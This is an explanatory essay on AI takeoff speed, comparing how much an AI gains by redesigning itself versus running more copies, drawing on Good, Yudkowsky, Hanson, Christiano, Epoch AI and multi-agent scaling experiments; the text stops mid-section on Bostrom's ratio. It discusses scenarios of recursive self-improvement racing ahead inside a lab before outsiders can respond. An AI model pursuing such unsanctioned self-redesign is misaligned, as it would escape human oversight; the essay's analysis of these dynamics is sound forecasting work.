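# Soft or hard takeoff: does an AI gain more by redesigning itself than by running more copies?

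## What do soft and hard takeoff mean, and what is the dispute about?

AI takeoff is the transition from AI that roughly matches human ability to AI far beyond it. In a soft takeoff, this transition lasts years or decades, and many organisations usually take part. In a hard takeoff, also called "foom", it lasts days to months, and one system or project usually leads. The difference matters partly because a soft takeoff would give more warning. A parliament can respond to a change that takes ten years, but probably not to one that takes six weeks.

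An AI that can do research can increase its output by running more copies of itself on more computing power, and it can also study and rewrite its own design. Much of the disagreement about takeoff is over how much more it would gain by rewriting than by copying. People who expect a soft takeoff tend to think the difference is small, while people who expect a hard one tend to think it is enormous.

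Writers draw the line between soft and hard takeoff in different places. Most define the terms by how long the takeoff lasts. In the glossary of LessWrong, a web forum that hosted much of the early debate, a soft takeoff takes years or decades and a hard one takes minutes, days or months. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), sets out the three bands that the philosopher Nick Bostrom used in his book *Superintelligence* (2014): slow means decades to centuries, moderate means months to years, and fast means minutes to days. An eight-month takeoff is therefore hard by LessWrong's definition but moderate by Bostrom's.

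Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, cares more about suddenness, which he measures by economic output. He calls a takeoff slow if output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within one year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 percent a year, which the world economy has never come near. Even this "slow" takeoff would feel extremely fast to anyone living through it, but it counts as slow because the rise is continuous.

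Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer on AI risk most closely associated with foom, cares most about how far one project pulls ahead of everyone else. Speed and concentration usually go together in these arguments, but one can occur without the other. The economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky's opponent in a long public debate, thinks machine intelligence could let the economy double within months but doubts that any one project would leave the others behind. Sarma and colleagues raise the possibility that abilities climb steeply inside a laboratory while the economy outside hardly changes. That would be fast by Bostrom's measure of elapsed time, but Christiano's test would show nothing until the laboratory put its systems to work.

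### Good's argument and the step it leaves out

The idea behind hard takeoff is older than the name. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British statistician I. J. Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one such activity, Good reasoned, this machine "could design even better machines", and there would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". The phrase is still in use. In *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, Olson (2026) reported a warning from AI pioneers that the world is not ready for an intelligence explosion.

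In an earlier version of the argument, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962) proposed building a machine with the latent intelligence of a gifted baby, educating it, teaching it how it was built, and asking it to design "a far more economical and larger machine". The new machine would gain in two separate ways, by being more economical, which means getting more done with the same hardware, and by having more hardware. Good did not ask which would contribute more, and people have since argued about nearly that question. Good thought a ceiling on machine intelligence was possible but unlikely, and explained in a note that "explosive" meant only faster progress than any science had ever seen.

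Good's argument omits the size of each improvement. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that Good implicitly assumes a chain in which the first AI creates a second, the second creates a third, and so on, each better at AI research than the last. If every machine designs a successor 10 percent more capable than itself, capability grows more than a hundredfold after fifty generations. But if the first successor is 10 percent better, the next 5 percent, the next 2.5 percent, and each later gain is half the one before, the total gain never exceeds about 21 percent, however long the chain runs. Good's premises are true in both cases, since every machine designs a better one, but only the first case looks anything like an explosion.

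Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) make the same objection in economic terms in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They argue that an explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find or if a scarce input slows the self-improvement loop. Yudkowsky also saw the gap. The opening chapter of his *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* quotes Good and is subtitled "Growth Rates of Cognitive Reinvestment", which frames the question as how much intelligence is gained from the intelligence invested.

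The speed of a takeoff depends on how long each improvement takes as well as how large it is. Ord uses "generation time" for the time it takes to get from one AI to its successor. Fifty generations take just under a year if each lasts a week. If each lasts six months, they take twenty-five years, and the same improvements produce a soft takeoff.

### Copies, speed and design

There are three ways to get more work out of an AI, and each needs computing power, or compute. Compute can be divided by purpose. Training compute is used to make a model, and inference compute is used to run it. Experimental compute is used to test research ideas, usually by training many smaller models to see which changes help.

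Copying means running more instances of the same AI on more compute. A company that has trained a model can run thousands of identical instances at once, and the main cost is inference compute. Faster running means each instance finishes its work sooner. This helps most when the steps of a problem must be done in order, because ten copies cannot take ten successive steps at once. Extra speed can come from better chips, which counts as a gain in compute, or from better code, which counts as a change of design.

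Redesign means any change an AI makes to its own weights, training method, surrounding program or supporting software. It also includes building a successor. The weights are the billions of numbers inside a neural network that determine how it behaves. Training sets them by passing enormous amounts of data through the network and adjusting the numbers a little at a time, so the training method and the choice of data are part of the design too. An ordinary program around the finished model, often called scaffolding, supplies tools, memory and instructions, while low-level software controls how the chips do the arithmetic. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* draws a similar boundary, counting as "software" every source of AI progress other than additional compute.

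Some of these parts are much easier for an AI to change than others. It can rewrite its scaffolding in an afternoon and restart. It can also look for faster ways to do the arithmetic. Ord mentions an early case in which researchers used AI to find a more efficient way to multiply matrices, the operation that makes up most of a neural network's computation. Fine-tuning, a short round of further training, can adjust the weights. But changing the network's structure or main training method generally means training a new model, which takes training compute, a good deal of time, and experimental compute beforehand to find out whether the change is worth making. Most redesign today therefore means building a successor, and the popular picture of a program editing its own source code fits only a small part of it.

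Redesign in this sense does not include work on chips. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes a loop in which AI improves software from one in which AI designs better chips and one in which AI and robots manufacture more chips. The two chip loops increase compute, which allows more copies to run.

Redesign becomes recursive self-improvement when it also makes the AI better at the next redesign. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces this sense of the term to Yudkowsky, who wanted to distinguish changes that expand the capacity to improve from changes that only raise performance at some task. For example, an AI that redesigns how it answers customer emails to make the process cheaper is no better at finding its next improvement, but it may be if it finds a better way to judge which experiments are worth running.

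One AI does not have to do all of this alone. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes the process as one that can run through a whole research system of AI agents, humans, automated tests and data centres, provided that each cycle adds to the capacity for the next. Ord uses the term just as broadly, even for cases where humans still do nearly all the work. Because the term covers both mild and runaway speed-ups, Cunningham and colleagues prefer to ask about self-sustaining acceleration, meaning AI progress that keeps speeding up without more human researchers or compute.

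Productivity here means research output per unit of compute. Copying does not raise it, since twice the compute runs twice the copies, which produce at most twice the research. A successful redesign does raise it, and can do so in two ways. The new design may do the same work with less compute, so that the same chips support more researchers. If this process became self-accelerating, Ord would call it an "efficiency explosion", or more precisely a "labour explosion". Or the new design may do work that no number of copies of the old one could do, which is closer to what Good had in mind. The first kind of gain is easier to compare with copying. A model that needs half as much compute to run is worth exactly one extra copy of itself, but there is no agreed way to work out how many ordinary researchers equal one brilliant one. Economic models of takeoff have mostly kept to efficiency because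 it is easier to measure. Ord regards their results as something of a lower bound, since an AI could also work on its intelligence.

### The two positions

Proponents of soft takeoff claim that redesign adds little beyond what the same effort would bring through copies and compute. Few of them deny that AI can improve AI. The writer Ramez Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, accepts that it already does and expects very rapid progress by the standards of other technologies, but estimates that the feedback loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Proponents argue that improvements to AI come in many small pieces, that later pieces are harder to find, and that most ideas need expensive tests before anyone knows whether they work. Hanson adds that useful ability comes from a large stock of tools and knowledge that no single project could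 build alone. On this view, a cleverer AI researcher would help, but the field would still advance at about the rate at which it can add researchers and chips.

Proponents of hard takeoff claim that a better design can be worth more than any number of copies that a project could afford to run, because copies of a mediocre researcher share the same blind spots. Yudkowsky's favourite evidence is that a small genetic difference between humans and chimpanzees makes a vast difference to what each can do. An AI that improves its own design also gets better at making further improvements, so its gains may compound in a way that gains from adding copies do not. Sarma and colleagues describe the scenario that worries people who hold this view, in which AI takes over most of AI research and makes years of progress in months or weeks, all inside a laboratory before the outside world has seen much of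 the result.

The two claims point to different takeoffs. Running more copies takes more compute, which depends on factories, power stations and investors. These take time and serve many customers, so growth through copying tends to be gradual and widely spread. A better design needs no new factory, and its owner can give it to every copy as soon as it is ready, so growth through redesign could be quick and could stay with whoever found the design first.

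The connection does not always hold, since a large increase in compute could produce fast growth without much redesign, and redesign that brought large gains could still be slow if each successor took months to train. Sarma and colleagues also describe a camp that doubts both routes. It expects shortages of hardware, data or theoretical insight to hold back progress however much AI contributes to research, with perhaps a decade or more between AI that can fully automate research and AI that far exceeds humans at nearly everything.

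Suppose a lab runs 1,000 AI researchers, all copies of one model. It could buy enough inference compute to run 2,000, which would double its research output, or somewhat less than double it if the new copies repeated work already under way. Or, if it had enough training and experimental compute to spare, it could have the 1,000 spend a month improving the model. All other research would stop, so the lab would lose 1,000 researcher-months of work. If the new model were 10 percent more productive, the lab would have the equivalent of 1,100 researchers and would need ten months to make up the loss, so buying the compute would have been better. If the new model were three times as productive, the lab would have the equivalent of 3,000 researchers and would make up the loss in about two weeks. It could then have the improved researchers spend another month on the model, but that month might bring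 a gain of only 10 percent instead of another tripling.

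## What does an AI gain by copying itself onto more compute?

A company that has just trained a model already has enough hardware to run an enormous number of copies of it. Training processes trillions of tokens (the words and word fragments that language models read and write), while a single running copy produces only a few dozen tokens a second. Once training ends, the company can use the same chips to run copies, which gives it a large workforce from the first day.

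### The number of copies

For each token it writes, a model does about two arithmetic operations per active weight, meaning each weight that takes part in producing that token. For each token it trains on, it does about six, because training also has to work out how to adjust the weights. Training on D tokens therefore takes as much computation as writing 3D tokens, however large the model is. If training lasted T seconds and a copy writes s tokens a second, the same chips could run this many copies for another T seconds:

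n = 3D / (s × T)

According to the technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V4-Pro model on 33 trillion tokens, and 49 billion of the model's weights are active at a time. Training therefore took about 10²⁵ operations, and writing a token takes about 98 billion, so the same amount of computation could produce 99 trillion tokens. Suppose training took 90 days and each copy writes 35 tokens a second, which is the slowest speed users will accept according to *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) by the AI trends research group Epoch AI. Each copy would then write about 272 million tokens in 90 days, so the training chips could run about 364,000 copies at once.

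Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson reached a similar figure in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They estimated that the compute behind a leading model of early 2025 could run hundreds of thousands of copies, each writing about ten words a second. At that slower speed, the DeepSeek example gives nearly a million. Eth and Davidson expected many millions within a few years, partly because larger models train on more data and partly because better software lets each copy run on less compute. A commenter on the 2026 LessWrong post *My picture of the present in AI* guessed that the largest new models took about 10²⁷ operations to train and have up to 1.2 trillion active weights. Those guesses imply about 1.5 million copies at 35 tokens a second.

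The real number of copies would be lower, because chips run models less efficiently than they train them. A model writes its tokens one after another, and the processors spend much of that time waiting for data from memory. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* assumes that chips reach 5 to 30 percent of their top speed when running models, whereas about 40 percent is reasonable for training. This correction alone cuts the 364,000 copies to between 45,000 and 270,000.

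Market prices imply even fewer copies. By Epoch AI's formula for converting operations into dollars, the DeepSeek training run would cost about $14 million on Nvidia H100 chips rented at $2 an hour. *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (2026) records DeepSeek's list price for V4-Pro as $3.96 per million tokens written, or half that at off-peak times. At those prices, $14 million would keep only 13,000 to 25,000 copies writing for 90 days. But the prices include any profit DeepSeek makes, which a lab running its own model would not have to pay.

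The number of copies also depends on how much text each one has to keep in context. Epoch AI estimated how many tokens the world's Nvidia Blackwell chips could produce at the end of 2025 if they all ran Kimi K2.6, an open model with about a trillion weights. With 8,000 tokens of text per request, they could produce 20 billion tokens a second, enough for about 570 million copies. With 128,000 tokens per request, they could produce 500 million a second, enough for 14 million copies. The lower figure is the closer estimate for an AI researcher that has to remember a large program and weeks of experimental results.

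These numbers don't measure how many human researchers the copies would equal. Epoch AI cites tests by METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, in which GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a software task that takes a person an hour. At that rate, the 364,000 copies would do the daily work of roughly 140,000 to 1.4 million people. Epoch AI applied this method to all the hardware OpenAI used to run models in autumn 2025, and combined the result with a more generous conversion based on the speed of human thought. It estimated 7 million "digital workers", with a range from 400,000 to about 300 million, counting only tasks that AI could already do.

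Eth and Davidson warn that the first AI able to do all of AI research might need thousands of seconds of thinking to match one second of an expert's. In that case, 10 million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts. They expect the thinking time needed to fall soon afterwards. For comparison, the leading AI labs together employed roughly 10,000 people in 2025, not all of them researchers.

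### Advantages over human staff

A human researcher takes more than twenty years to raise and educate, and then some months to settle into a job, while a copy of an AI is ready as soon as its weights have loaded. The copy also has exactly the skills of the original, whereas a lab that hires thousands of people quickly has to accept weaker candidates. Robin Hanson's vision of an economy of copied human minds starts from the same two advantages of copying.

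In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt and Eli Lifland imagine an ordinary lab of 4,000 people and an automated lab of 200,000 AI copies, each as good as one of the world's hundred best researchers and fifty times as fast as a human. Both labs have the same total compute over a year. Their best guess is that the automated lab would improve its algorithms about twenty times faster than the ordinary one.

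They reach that guess by imagining the opposite change, in which the ordinary lab has only 800 people, none better than today's median, and one week instead of a year. They think this lab would make at most about a tenth of the progress, and they see no particular reason why labour should matter a great deal below today's level and hardly at all above it. The argument is useful for testing the belief that a slower, smaller lab would make far less progress but a faster, larger one would gain little. But it includes no measurements, and a reader who thinks experiments are the real constraint can reject the assumption that adding labour has effects comparable to removing it.

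Running each copy faster is a separate advantage from running more copies. At 35 tokens a second, a copy writes about four times as fast as a person thinks, assuming Epoch AI's figure of 380 words a minute for human thought. Greenblatt and Lifland's factor of fifty includes a factor of three for working around the clock and some allowance for easier sharing of information between models. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a detailed scenario of AI development, projects that a leading company will run about a million copies at fifty times human thinking speed by the end of 2027, using 6 percent of its compute. A copy that runs fifty times faster needs at least as much hardware as fifty slow ones, so a lab has to choose between faster copies and more of them.

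Copies can also pool what they learn. If one of a million copies finds that a tool fails on large files, the others don't have to discover it again. Epoch AI suggests that this could let AI systems build up knowledge much faster than people do. In most current systems, however, the weights stay fixed while the model works. Copies can share a lesson as a written note or code, but putting it into the weights is a form of redesign, so some of the benefits attributed to copying depend on changing the AI.

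Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* mentions a more mundane benefit, which is that AI models presumably won't leave a lab to found a competitor, as human researchers sometimes do.

### Why twice the copies yield less than twice the research

Economists usually describe the parallelisation penalty with an exponent. If N researchers work side by side, their combined rate of progress is proportional to N raised to the power λ, where λ is 1 if there is no penalty and smaller if there is one. A lab that goes from 1,000 copies to 2,000 would speed up its progress by 62 percent if λ is 0.7, but by only 23 percent if λ is 0.3. Whether the lab gets more for its money by running more copies or by redesigning the model could depend on which value is right.

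Greenblatt and Lifland in effect use both values, 0.7 for the step from 800 staff to 4,000 and 0.3 for the step from 4,000 to 200,000, because they think the penalty grows with the size of the workforce. At 0.3, fifty times as many researchers provide only 3.2 times as much effective labour. Making every researcher fifty times faster carries no such penalty, so nearly all the extra labour in their automated lab comes from speed. The two factors multiply labour by about 160, but Greenblatt and Lifland guess that progress would be only twenty times faster, assuming the lab has no more compute for experiments than before.

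Both exponents are assumptions, and the lower one is deliberately harsh. Their values matter because, Epoch AI argues, a severe limit on parallel research could prevent an explosion and a milder one could delay it.

Part of the penalty comes from steps that have to happen in order. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) compares teams of AI agents to parallel computers, where the part of a job that can't be split up limits the total speed-up (Amdahl's law). Suppose a project would take one copy 100 days, including 10 days of steps that each need the result of the one before. Ten copies would finish it in 19 days. A thousand would need just over 10 days, and a million would be barely faster. Finishing in under 10 days would require faster copies or a better way of doing the sequential work.

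Coordination also takes time. Ten agents that all talk to each other form 45 pairs, and a hundred form 4,950. A manager or a set of fixed roles reduces the number of conversations, but someone then has to summarise, and summaries leave things out. Fred Brooks made a similar point about software teams in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), where he argued that adding programmers to a late project makes it later. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) cites several studies in which the gains from more AI agents level off or reverse, and attributes this to duplicated output, lack of variety and coordination overhead.

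Lack of variety may be the most serious of these for research. Copies of one model have learned the same things from the same data, though their behavior varies because each picks its words partly at random and may have different instructions. If each attempt at a problem has an independent 5 percent chance of success, at least one of sixty attempts will succeed about 95 percent of the time. But if the model lacks an idea that the problem requires, the chance is zero however many attempts it makes. Greenblatt and Lifland accept that, for this reason, AIs could match any individual human researcher and still do worse than a group of human researchers. Their estimate assumes that someone has fixed the lack of variety.

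### Experiments with teams and repeated attempts

The first form of copying that researchers measured carefully was letting a model attempt the same problem many times. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Bradley Brown and colleagues had a model try real software repairs up to 250 times each. It solved 15.9 percent of them with one attempt, and 56 percent when at least one of 250 attempts had to succeed. Automatic tests could identify the successful repairs. Without such tests, the usual methods of choosing among answers stopped improving after a few hundred attempts, even though further attempts produced correct answers to more problems.

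Later experiments have looked at agents that work together. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team. It tested 260 combinations of model, task and team, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In one kind of team, the agents worked alone and pooled their output at the end. In the others, they reported to a coordinator, talked among themselves, or did both. The table compares each team's success rate with that of a single agent.

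| Task | Weakest kind of team | Strongest kind of team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% | +81% |
| Web research | −35% | +9% |
| Office tasks | −11% | +6% |
| Command-line work | −19% | +2% |
| Software repair | −15% | −2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −70% | −39% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide because several agents can search news and company filings at once. A single agent succeeded 35 percent of the time, and a team with a coordinator succeeded 63 percent of the time. The Minecraft tasks are short chains in which each step depends on the last. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted it. A team assigned one agent to look up the recipe, another to check the stock that all of them could already see, and a third to do the work, and it spent much of its budget on messages.

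Teams also tended to do worse than a single agent on tasks where the single agent already succeeded more than 45 percent of the time. If that pattern holds, copies lose value on a task as the AI gets better at it, though they may become useful on harder tasks. The 45 percent threshold is only a rough guide, because the statistical model behind it explains little more than a third of the variation in results.

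The experiment also gave every team the same total budget as the single agent, which could spend it on more rounds of work. The results therefore show what happens when copies divide a fixed amount of compute. A lab that buys new compute for each new copy should do better than the table suggests. The models are from 2025, and newer ones may coordinate better.

Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, let total compute grow. They had one to eight copies of the same model hold a three-round discussion, after which one copy gave the final answer. With the larger models, accuracy tended to rise and then fall as copies were added. On abstract algebra, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B scored 61 percent with two copies, 73 percent with four and 65 percent with eight. Small models never gained from extra copies. Large groups hurt accuracy most on formal logic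 and algebra, and less on questions of fact. Because every copy read all earlier messages, the number of tokens grew with the square of the number of copies, so eight copies used far more than eight times as many tokens as one.

These results are weaker than the smooth rise and fall suggests. Each subject had 17 questions, which the researchers ran three times, so the drop from 73 to 65 percent amounts to four answers out of 51. The models were old by 2026, and a discussion in which everyone reads everything is a poor way to organise a large group. Li and colleagues padded all the discussions to the same length to rule out the possibility that models simply do badly with long texts, and accuracy still fell in the larger groups. They also mention an experiment by Qian and colleagues that limited which agents could talk to each other. Performance then kept rising, though ever more slowly, as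 the group grew to hundreds or thousands of agents.

Copies help most when a job breaks into pieces that agents can do separately, or when a reliable test that is easy to run can pick the best of many attempts. They help much less when each step depends on the one before, when nobody can tell a good answer from a bad one, or when the model lacks the necessary idea. AI research includes plenty of both kinds of work. A thousand copies could try a thousand ways to make a piece of code run faster and keep the fastest, but they might all agree on the same mistaken line of research. So the number of copies needed to match one better researcher varies from task to task.

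### The price of copies

On tasks that AI can do, a copy is usually much cheaper than a person. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 could do an hour of debugging for $1 to $10, compared with $50 to $100 for a software engineer. Longer projects can be cheap too. In the month-long virtual cell campaign, DeepSeek agents working on computer models of living cells used 75 billion tokens, at a list price of about $3,300. About 98 percent of the tokens were text the system had already processed and stored, which DeepSeek sells at a steep discount. Training jobs on rented chips cost about $4,000 more.

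A lab can afford thousands of copies at such prices, but to run millions it has to find enough chips. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity for running models grows about 3.4-fold a year, while demand at current prices grows roughly tenfold. Some of Apple's software engineers can reportedly spend up to $300 a day on tokens. To run more AI researchers, a lab has to outbid customers like these for computing capacity or turn away some of its own customers.

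How fast a lab can add copies therefore depends on how fast its compute grows. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's compute quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, to the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100 chips. If a lab used such growth to run four times as many unchanged copies each year, their research output would rise 2.6-fold a year with the milder penalty and only 1.5-fold with the harsher one. The lab could add copies faster for a while by using chips that now serve its customers. But OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between serving users and research, so shutting down its products would only have doubled its research compute. To multiply its AI researchers much further, it would have had to take chips from training and experiments.

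## Why might an AI that redesigns itself gain far more than copies would?

A better design raises the output of every copy a lab already runs, without any extra chips. Yudkowsky argues that this gain could be far larger than anything a lab would get by adding copies. Most of the argument dates from an exchange of blog posts with Hanson in late 2008, which Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013) published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, restated it in the language of economics. It rests on four premises:

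1. People have improved their tools, knowledge and institutions enormously, while the brain that makes these improvements has hardly changed.
2. An AI could change its equivalent of the brain, the part that does the improving.
3. A gain in that part helps with every later improvement, so gains can compound.
4. Small changes to the design of a mind can make a very large difference to what it can do.

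If the premises hold, an AI that is good at AI design should work on its own design before it buys hardware for more copies. Yudkowsky accordingly judges that extra computing power helps least when used for more minds, more when used for larger or faster minds, and most when used for better-designed minds. This judgement is informal, and he gives no measurements to support it.

Hardware still matters under this ranking, because hardware and design each make the other more valuable. Yudkowsky's example is a $1 million innovation that improves all of a company's processes by 1 percent, which is a terrible investment for a $10 million company but a great one for a $1 billion company. Similarly, a better design is worth more to a lab that can apply it to a million copies.

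### Cascade, cycle, insight and recursion

Yudkowsky describes four ways in which steady effort can produce sudden progress. One is a cascade, in which one improvement opens the way to a different one. *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008) gives the example of farming, which led to writing although the first farmers weren't trying to invent it. Farmers stayed in one place and traded repeatedly, which led to records of debts, and those records led to writing.

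A cycle feeds the output of a process back into the same process. In a nuclear reactor, for example, each uranium atom that splits releases neutrons, which can split more atoms. An insight is a piece of knowledge that makes many problems easier to solve, as calculus did. Insights often lead to other insights, but they don't form a neat cycle, since nobody can repeat what Newton did and get a calculus twice as powerful.

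Recursion occurs when a process changes whatever carries it out. Yudkowsky's *Recursion, Magic* (2008) compares an ordinary computer mouse with an imaginary one that raises its inventor's IQ by one point with each click. The ordinary mouse makes people a little better at some jobs, perhaps including designing computers, but people still do nearly all the work. The imaginary mouse would make its inventor better at inventing the next device, and the one after that.

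Yudkowsky's *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008) illustrates the effect of compounding with a $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year. Someone who spends the $500 every year has the same income forever. Someone who reinvests it at the same rate has about $115,000 after fifty years. Human knowledge compounds to some extent, because discoveries help people make further discoveries. But so far people haven't used those discoveries to build larger, faster or better-designed brains.

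### Has the human brain stayed the same?

The premise that brains hardly changed looks sound for the few thousand years in which people developed most of their technology. The inventors of writing and the transistor had brains of about the same size, with the same parts. Yudkowsky mentions molecular evidence that human genes may have changed up to a hundred times faster after farming began. Much of that change may have involved digesting milk and wheat or adapting to different amounts of sunlight, and none of it produced a new kind of brain.

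A better objection is that people think with more than their brains. With writing, mathematics and a computer, someone can work out things that a hunter-gatherer with an identical brain could not. On this view, people have long been improving their own ability to make improvements, and an AI that did the same would be continuing an old trend. Hanson asked during the debate why only changes to mental architecture should count as recursive.

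Yudkowsky replied that the important question is how much of each gain goes into making still better tools. Computers have made office workers faster at many things, but most office work does nothing to improve computers. He guessed that the tools of the computer age made people about 10 percent better at the work of making better tools, and doubted that computer science would be very far behind if nobody had invented the mouse. Hanson thought 10 percent was much too low, but neither had a measurement.

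People have become more capable even though the brain's design has stayed fixed. Human progress therefore already includes some feedback, which weakens the contrast between human history and a self-improving AI. Yudkowsky's argument depends on the feedback in an AI being much stronger.

### Could an AI improve the part that does the improving?

Salamon (2011) argued that once an AI is better at AI design than the programmers who built it, each improvement it makes to itself "improves the thing that does the improving". She expected a large population of such AIs, running faster than humans, to produce a rapid series of these improvements. In this scenario, copies and speed would add to the effect of redesign.

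In 2021 Yudkowsky imagined giving three new abilities to the mathematician John von Neumann, whom many colleagues considered the cleverest person they had ever met. Von Neumann could run some chains of thought at high speed, read his own source code, and try out altered versions of himself. Yudkowsky thinks this von Neumann could very likely raise himself to superintelligence, although he might hold back for fear of damaging his own goals. Somewhat less brilliant people might manage it too, and an AI made of separate parts that it could test one at a time might even do it starting from below human level.

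This example requires much less of the AI than Good's argument did. An AI that is excellent at computer science might be enough, even if it is poor at persuading people. Yudkowsky treats a fast von Neumann with many parallel lines of thought as a practical upper limit on the ability needed for self-improvement. If that mind could not build something better than itself, human researchers could not either. In 2013 he guessed that the process could start well below this limit, but well above the level of the automatic code improvers of the time.

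The example also depends on copying, because von Neumann has to run each altered version of himself to try it out. Comparing a thousand versions means running all of them.

Access to its own design is not enough for an AI to make such gains. Yudkowsky discusses Eurisko, a program the computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote around 1980, which could rewrite all its rules of thumb, including its rules for inventing new rules. It started with a rule to investigate extreme cases and from that developed a rule to investigate cases close to the extremes. It became champion of the war game Traveller without having played a human before. But its changes to itself led to fewer and fewer useful new ones, and it stalled even though Lenat stepped in to remove bad rules. *Recursion, Magic* attributes this to a lack of insight, because Eurisko could change any of its rules but had little ability to tell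 which changes would help.

A modern AI faces a related difficulty, because nobody can read a neural network's weights the way they could read the source code in Yudkowsky's example. A reader who commented on Yudkowsky's *Hard Takeoff* (2008) argued that each improvement makes an AI more complex, and that the complexity may grow faster than the AI's ability to understand itself. The reader granted that such an AI could still build a better successor.

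With that concession, most of the premise holds. Human researchers train better models without understanding the weights of the old ones, so an AI could presumably do the same, though it would need a new training run each time. Yudkowsky has also said that AI based on deep learning (the training of large neural networks) became capable and general much earlier than implied by the view he had defended against Hanson. Much of this progress came from more compute and human research, with very little self-redesign. He denies that this refutes him, because he never claimed that AI would have to improve itself to reach human level.

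### The factor k

Whether gains compound depends on how much further gain each one brings. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built from uranium and graphite at the University of Chicago in 1942. Its behavior depended on k, the average number of neutrons that each neutron produces in the next round of fission. The reaction keeps growing if k is above 1, because each round is larger than the last, but levels off if k is below 1.

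Fermi had calculated that k would pass 1 between the 56th and 57th layers of the pile. With the 57th in place, his team pulled out a neutron-absorbing rod a little at a time. After each pull the neutron count rose and then levelled off, until Fermi announced that the next pull would make it climb without stopping. That pull brought k to 1.0006, and the count doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, rising about 16,000-fold. If k had been 0.9994, each neutron from outside would have led to only about 1,700 in total before the reaction died out. The pile's behaviour with 56 layers was therefore a very poor guide to its behaviour with 57.

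The pile also shows that the speed of growth depends on delays as well as on k. About 0.6 percent of the neutrons came out late, from the decay of fission products, and without them k would have been 0.9946. The reaction could therefore grow no faster than these delayed neutrons allowed. If the immediate neutrons alone had given a k of 1.0006, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. In AI, the delay is the time it takes to test an idea, train a successor or build a chip factory. Yudkowsky expects an AI to prefer improvements with short delays, such as better code or rented hardware, because it can reinvest them sooner. If the gains kept compounding, a method that added a tenth of a percent to capability every hour would multiply it by more than 6,000 in a year, compared with 100 for a method that delivered a hundredfold gain once a year.

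Yudkowsky accepts that k can easily be too low. An optimising compiler translates programs into machine code and makes them run faster. Suppose a compiler works on itself and becomes 20 percent faster. It can then search for improvements a little longer, so a second round brings the total gain to 24 percent and a third to 24.8 percent. The total never passes 25 percent, because each gain is only a fifth as large as the one before. In a comment on *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky agreed that most AIs would not take off and that some could remain stuck more or less forever.

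He describes three broad possibilities. In an "intelligence fizzle", k is below 1 because good ideas run out quickly, and millions of von Neumanns accomplish only a little more than one. In an "intelligence combustion", k is slightly above 1, as it seems to have been for the world economy, and growth speeds up gradually as AIs take over more of the work. In an "intelligence explosion", k is well above 1 and the delays are short.

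Yudkowsky thinks the middle case is unlikely for an AI that improves itself. In *Recursive Self-Improvement* (2008), another post from the debate, he argues that such a process should either flatline or "foom", since steady progress at a human pace would require returns to diminish at exactly the right rate. The reactor comparison doesn't support a claim this strong. Adding a layer of uranium had a predictable effect on k, but an AI cannot apply the same improvement to the same line of code twice. As it uses up the easy improvements, k may fall, so the AI could gain quickly for a few rounds and then stop well short of superintelligence.

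The world economy also counts against the claim that a process must either level off or explode. People have reinvested their knowledge and wealth for centuries, and for long periods growth has been roughly exponential. Yudkowsky has suggested that bureaucracy and conflicting incentives hold human growth back and that an AI would not have them. Their absence might make k higher for an AI, but his suggestion does not establish how much higher.

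### Chalmers's thesis and Bostrom's ratio

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) stated the assumption behind compounding more exactly. His proportionality thesis holds that, within some class of systems, a more intelligent system can design proportionally more intelligent systems. If one AI is 10 percent more intelligent than another, its best design will be 10 percent more intelligent than the other's. Chalmers thought the effect might well be larger, because small differences between designers can lead to very different results. For example, Alan Turing helped to invent the computer, while an average person of his time would have contributed nothing of importance.

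Chalmers's thesis can be written as k = 1, where k is the percentage gain from each redesign divided by the gain from the one before. If the first redesign makes an AI 10 percent more capable and k is 1, the AI would be about 11 times as capable after 25 redesigns as it was at the start. If k is 0.9, it would be only 2.5 times as capable, and it would never reach three times, however many redesigns followed. If k is 1.1, it would be about 2,700 times as capable, and the last redesign alone would have almost doubled its ability.

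These figures rely on the phrase "10 percent more intelligent", which has no clear meaning. IQ scores rank people against each other and have no true zero, so someone with an IQ of 140 is not twice as intelligent as someone with an IQ of 70. The successive gains may look equal on one scale and shrink on another. Researchers can test the thesis only if it refers to something they can measure, such as how much compute a model needs to reach a given level.

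In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom put the matter as a ratio:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

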